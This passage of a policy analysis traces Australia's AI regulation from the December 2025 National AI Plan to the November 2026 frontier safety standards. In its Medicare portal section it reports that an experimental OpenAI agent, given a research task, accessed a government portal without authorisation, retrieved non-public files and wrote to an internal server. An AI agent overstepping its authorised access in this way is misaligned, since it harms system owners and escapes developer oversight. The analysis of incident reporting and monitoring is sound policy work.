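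The chapter sets no deadline for finishing the reviews of existing law. The Productivity Commission had recommended pausing the guardrails until those reviews were done, but the government abandoned the guardrails while some reviews were still under way. The government also did not promise to make AI-specific regulation a last resort. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

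The main new institution was the Australian AI Safety Institute. A week before the plan, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, had announced it in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* as the government's centre of expertise on AI safety. In *National AI Plan*, they committed A$29.9 million to set it up in early 2026.

The institute would study both "upstream" risks, which arise from a model's abilities and training, and "downstream" harms to the people affected by its use. It would test models, share its findings with other countries' institutes, and advise ministers where laws might need updating. This gave the government a way to examine general-purpose models that the sector regulators lacked. But enforcement stayed with those regulators, and the ministers announced no power for the institute to demand a model, its test results or its training records.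 It would depend on what developers chose to share and what any user could learn from the public product.

### Why the government changed course

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources justified relying on existing law on the grounds that Australia's laws are largely technology-neutral, regulators already know their sectors, and the approach is flexible enough to keep up with the technology while giving businesses certainty. The department also argued that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, an argument it had used in 2024 in favour of the guardrails.

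Difficulty of enforcement was not among these reasons. The department described existing laws as "actively enforced" and expected the institute to help regulators make AI companies comply. The decision would not have solved the enforcement problem either, because a consumer regulator pursuing a developer with no Australian office faces much the same obstacles as an AI regulator would.

Other motives have to be inferred. The plan resembles the Productivity Commission's advice closely enough that the interim report probably influenced it, although the safety chapter does not cite the commission or its A$116 billion estimate. The government did not follow the commission on everything, and ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, an idea on which the commission had sought comment. The wish to attract data centres may also have mattered, since companies had announced projects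 that could grow to more than A$100 billion.

Relations with Washington are another possible motive. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies, and by December Australia had agreed to negotiate a technology deal with the United States. The department mentioned the deal but did not link it to the guardrails.

The Productivity Commission signed its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), on 10 December and published it on 19 December, so the report could not have influenced public debate before the decision. In it, the commission welcomed the plan and left its headline estimate unchanged, but added that even a 0.5% productivity gain would be worth about A$26 billion. It also objected that the guardrails regulate processes such as testing and record keeping instead of outcomes, and so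 do not directly prevent harm. The same is true of most pre-market rules, including those for medicines, which exist because some harms are too serious to address only after they occur.

The Productivity Commission accepted that reasoning for cars. Vehicle models must meet Australian design rules before anyone can import them, because technology-neutral law would not deal adequately with dangerous defects. This pre-market rule covers a product that Australia mostly imports, so it is a closer precedent for the guardrails than the commission acknowledged. Enforcement differs, because customs officers can hold a car at the port but not an AI model running on a server overseas.

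### Reactions and public opinion

Business largely got what it had asked for. The Productivity Commission recorded that, in submissions on the interim report, the Business Council of Australia, Amazon, National Australia Bank and the AIIA supported delaying mandatory rules. Williams (2025) reported in *Australia's National AI Plan to boost skills, safety & business* that industry groups welcomed the plan's focus on turning research into commercial products.

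The Australian Council of Trade Unions had taken the other side, arguing in its submission that workplace law did not do enough to make employers consult staff about AI. In the plan, the government promised to consult unions and give them a part in shaping how workplaces adopt AI, but it did not promise a new law requiring this. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) welcomed the commitments on workers and privacy but dismissed them as aspirations, and accused the government of giving in to Big Tech. The Greens senator David Shoebridge criticised "glib assurances" about existing law, according to the Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*.

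Academics were mostly critical. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre had told the commission that, because AI systems are opaque, existing laws are extremely hard to apply to them without an overarching Act. One expert quoted by Scimex noted that only the last three of the plan's nine actions dealt with safety, and wondered whether technology companies would conclude that they could put profit first.

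Surveys show Australians are wary of AI and want it regulated. In late 2024 and early 2025, KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries, including roughly 1,000 in Australia. Only 36% of the Australians were willing to trust AI, 78% were concerned about negative outcomes, and 77% agreed that AI regulation was necessary. Thirty percent thought current laws and safeguards were adequate.

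A poll for the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, tried to measure how much regulation people would accept. Davis and colleagues, who did not give the sample size, reported that 61% chose a "balanced but firm" approach that would protect people while fostering innovation. Few people would object to that wording. When the pollsters removed that option, 64% backed strict regulation even at the expense of innovation and productivity. The second result is more informative because it involves a trade-off, although removing the middle option forced moderate respondents to pick a side. Neither result shows whether people would prefer a new AI Act to stricter enforcement of Australia's existing laws.

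## The 2026 OpenAI breach and the return of mandatory rules

On 15 July 2026, seven months after the government published the National AI Plan, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in a speech at the University of Sydney that it would legislate on AI after all. He called AI a bigger challenge and a bigger opportunity than social media, according to *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?* (Matulionyte, 2026). He also warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

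The planned law mainly covered data centres and copyright, and had little in common with the guardrails. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI under which large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, reduce their demand when the grid needed it, and use as little water as possible. Companies could not train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. The ministers expected the standards to become law early in 2027.

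Australia can enforce rules on data centres fairly easily, because the buildings are in the country and need a grid connection. The copyright promise is harder to keep, because Australian copyright law generally covers copying done in Australia, and most training happens elsewhere.

On the day of the speech, the government set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) to prepare the law. According to PM&C's *Office of AI*, the office's second task is to "unlock AI training in Australia", so the officials who write the rules for AI companies are also trying to attract them. State and territory leaders later agreed that the energy, water and land use of large data centres needed managing, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet*.

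In a separate release, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, six ministers, including Wells and Rishworth, promised to legislate a "digital duty of care", which would require AI companies to build safety into their products and act on potential harms in advance. The other priorities mostly continued the December 2025 approach of adjusting existing law. They included a second round of privacy reform, a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, and possible changes to consumer law to address both surveillance-based pricing by retailers and AI agents that shop for people.

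None of this was aimed at a model that misbehaves while its developer is still training or testing it. Albanese gave his speech almost four weeks after an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, but the government did not learn of the break-in until September.

### The Medicare portal

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs it. OpenAI was using an experimental model as an agent, meaning it could take a series of actions on the internet to complete a task. The model was intended for internal training and evaluation, and it did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) described the task as research into government spending per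 person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained unauthorised access to the Medicare portal. Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, but it happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

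The agent retrieved public and non-public files, including parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login credentials, deleted any data or kept a way to regain access. Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, although an investigation was continuing. The information the agent took has since become public, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

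The direct harm therefore seems to have been small, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effect on government systems minor. He and Albanese objected more to the delay. On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct what happened.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a Services Australia address that receives security tip-offs from the public and that staff check once a day. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it to the government's cybersecurity centre. The prime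 minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

A duty to report incidents would mainly shorten the 29 days, because a company can report only what it knows. The 54 days before that depended on how closely OpenAI watched its own models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly. No rule for developers would have prevented the government's own nine-day delay.

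OpenAI apologised in September and conceded that it "should have handled our response better". Albanese told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long.

### A gap in existing law

The National AI Plan had relied on existing law to deal with AI risks, but this case did not fit that law well. The New Indian Express reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to someone who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medicine spending, and the company said it had not authorised what the model did, so a prosecutor might struggle to find anyone with that intent. Privacy law is of little use if the agent took no personal information. OpenAI also seems to have had no clear duty to tell Australia about the breach.

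One case is enough to show that a gap exists, but it reveals very little about how well existing law handles ordinary uses of AI, such as recruitment and lending, which took up much of the 2024 debate. It also doesn't show that closing the gap requires an AI-specific law. The Productivity Commission had advised governments to try technology-neutral law first, and Parliament could make a company liable for failing to prevent break-ins by any software it runs. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, and a company can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribe. Such an offence would give developers a reason to be careful, but it would not allow a regulator to examine a model before something went wrong.

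The breach was also partly an ordinary computer security failure. The portal had a weakness that a human intruder might also have found, and in late September the government told departments to urgently review their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

### The rapid review

On 24 September PM&C published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of the incident. The review would examine how companies should report AI incidents, how agencies should share the information, and whether current offences, penalties and enforcement were enough to deter breaches. PM&C led the review with help from the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cybersecurity and electronic intelligence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which was therefore helping to review its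 own response.

The government released the 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but the main legal ones commit it only to considering changes. Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory reporting, within a set time, of cyber incidents caused by AI agents and of "misaligned" behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. It gives no start date. Another recommendation is for agencies to examine criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it neglected reasonable precautions against its models behaving harmfully. For this offence, prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone at the company intended the break-in.

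Much of the rest concerns the government itself. The review recommended AI training for agency staff, stronger basic cyber defences and fewer government systems reachable from the internet. It also asked the AI Safety Institute to work out what capacity it needs for research and testing. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans have until the end of 2026 to report how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover.

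### The standards announced in November

Albanese went further on the same day and announced binding safety and security standards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, listed six requirements. A company would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment;
- identify and reduce the serious risks of its models;
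- notify the government of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of its models;
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework;
- keep up with changes in the standards as the technology develops.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the standards, with financial penalties for companies that do not comply. It would work with the AI Safety Institute, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

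None of this is law yet. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported correctly that future legislation would establish the regulator, although So wrote that the government had already established it. The AI standards legislation is to include the safety requirements alongside the data centre and copyright rules. At the start of December, the government still planned that legislation for 2027. It has not announced the size of the penalties or how quickly a company would have to report an incident.

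Albanese exaggerated when he called Australia a "first mover", because the EU's AI Act already has similar duties for the riskiest general-purpose models. A national regulator with powers over frontier companies would still be a large change from the December 2025 plan.

The new scheme is narrower than the one the government proposed in 2024, though it goes further in some respects.

| | September 2024 proposal | November 2026 plan |
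|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What triggers a duty | A use that could cause serious harm, or the general-purpose nature of the model | Developing or deploying a frontier model; for notification, an incident |
| Who checks | The developer, a third party or a government body (undecided) | Independent evaluators, not yet named |
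| Who enforces | Existing regulators or a new one (undecided) | A new AI safety regulator |
| Reports of incidents to government | Not expressly required | Required, with no time limit announced |
| What is left out | Defence and national security, for separate treatment | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions; models below the frontier |

The 2024 guardrails would probably not have prevented the Medicare breach even if Parliament had passed them. Developers would have had to meet most of their duties before releasing a model, and OpenAI had not released this one. Deployers would have reported incidents to developers, but this model had no deployer. The proposed duty to disclose large training runs came closest to an early warning. The government might have learned from it that the model existed, but not what the model had done. The November standards deal with this problem directly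 by covering every stage of development.

But they do nothing for a job applicant whose CV an Australian recruiter runs through an American model. Neither the recruiter nor a bank that uses a model to refuse loans would have new duties, and the applicant would still depend on discrimination and privacy law. The framework for automated decisions that ministers promised in July covers only federal agencies, and it is not clear how far the digital duty of care would apply to a recruiter or a bank.

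The government has therefore kept the 2024 proposal's duties on foreign developers, which are the hardest to enforce, and left out the duties on Australian deployers, which it could have enforced easily. It did so because sector regulators can already pursue a recruiter or a bank, while no Australian regulator was responsible for the models themselves. As a result, much of the new law's value depends on whether foreign companies comply.

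The definition of "frontier" also needs to be more precise. Government documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the leading edge of current capability, according to The New Indian Express. This excludes the small downloadable models that the 2024 paper would have covered, but a company cannot tell from it whether its second-best model counts, or when last year's model stops counting. The legislation will need a test, such as a computing threshold or a list kept by the regulator.

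### Responses from OpenAI, Parliament and critics

OpenAI did not oppose the rules. In early October, Kwon had told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). After the November announcement, a spokesperson said OpenAI would work with the government on the draft legislation and was studying the proposed measures.

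The inquiry was run by a joint select committee on AI, which Parliament had set up in August with members from both main parties. The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with its early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and to let companies train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them. Both ideas go beyond what Albanese announced a month later.

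The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and a senator's concern about interference. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian that it was disappointing that committee members had not asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reported that when Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, the opposition senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not sent members any questions.

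The committee was bipartisan, so its early advice suggests that outside checks on AI companies have some support in the opposition. In his public comments on the letter, Duniam stressed that Australian copyright holders should control the use of their work and be compensated for it.

The committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations and discussed the proposed regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee also wanted a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and penalties for companies that do not pay for copyright material. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that it supported frontier training in Australia, with conditions on the companies involved and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use.

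Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain by attracting the computers that train models. She saw the current copyright licensing arrangements as the main obstacle. Some local technology companies and AI experts disagreed with this focus, telling a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia should build its own AI capability instead of relying solely on American companies training models there, according to *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026).

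### Leverage over a foreign developer

Arabia's argument matters most for enforcement. In 2024, the government's main leverage was access to Australian customers, but a company that trains models in Australia also has expensive equipment there and needs permission to operate it. OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A regulator could more easily fine a company with a stake in such a project and collect the money, or make the project's approval depend on compliance.

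Australia's desire for the investment limits this leverage. The rapid review urged the government to encourage frontier companies to set up research and training in the country, and the Office of AI has the same aim. While it is competing for data centres, the government may hesitate to threaten one. The promise of strong copyright protection conflicts with the effort to attract training, since it could persuade companies to train elsewhere and leave Australia with less to bargain with.

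OpenAI's behaviour after the breach is only weak evidence of how a developer would respond to pressure. The company reported the incident, apologised and sent a senior executive to answer questions, though it had no clear legal duty to. But it reported late, and a reporting rule is a very small burden for it. Nobody has yet asked it to delay a release or stop a training run because an Australian regulator objected. A company with no data centre in Sydney and few Australian customers might have been less helpful.

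The requirement for independent evaluation will be a harder test because evaluators need access to the models. Wells and colleagues said in July that the AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier systems, but they did not name the systems or mention any agreement with a developer. Testing public products would not have revealed the June breach, which involved a model that only OpenAI could use. To find a similar problem early, an evaluator would need to see models during training, or at least records of what those models did.

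The November standards also apply only to companies operating in Australia. The Medicare portal was open to the internet, so a developer with no Australian office, customers or data centre could cause the same kind of breach without being subject to the new law.
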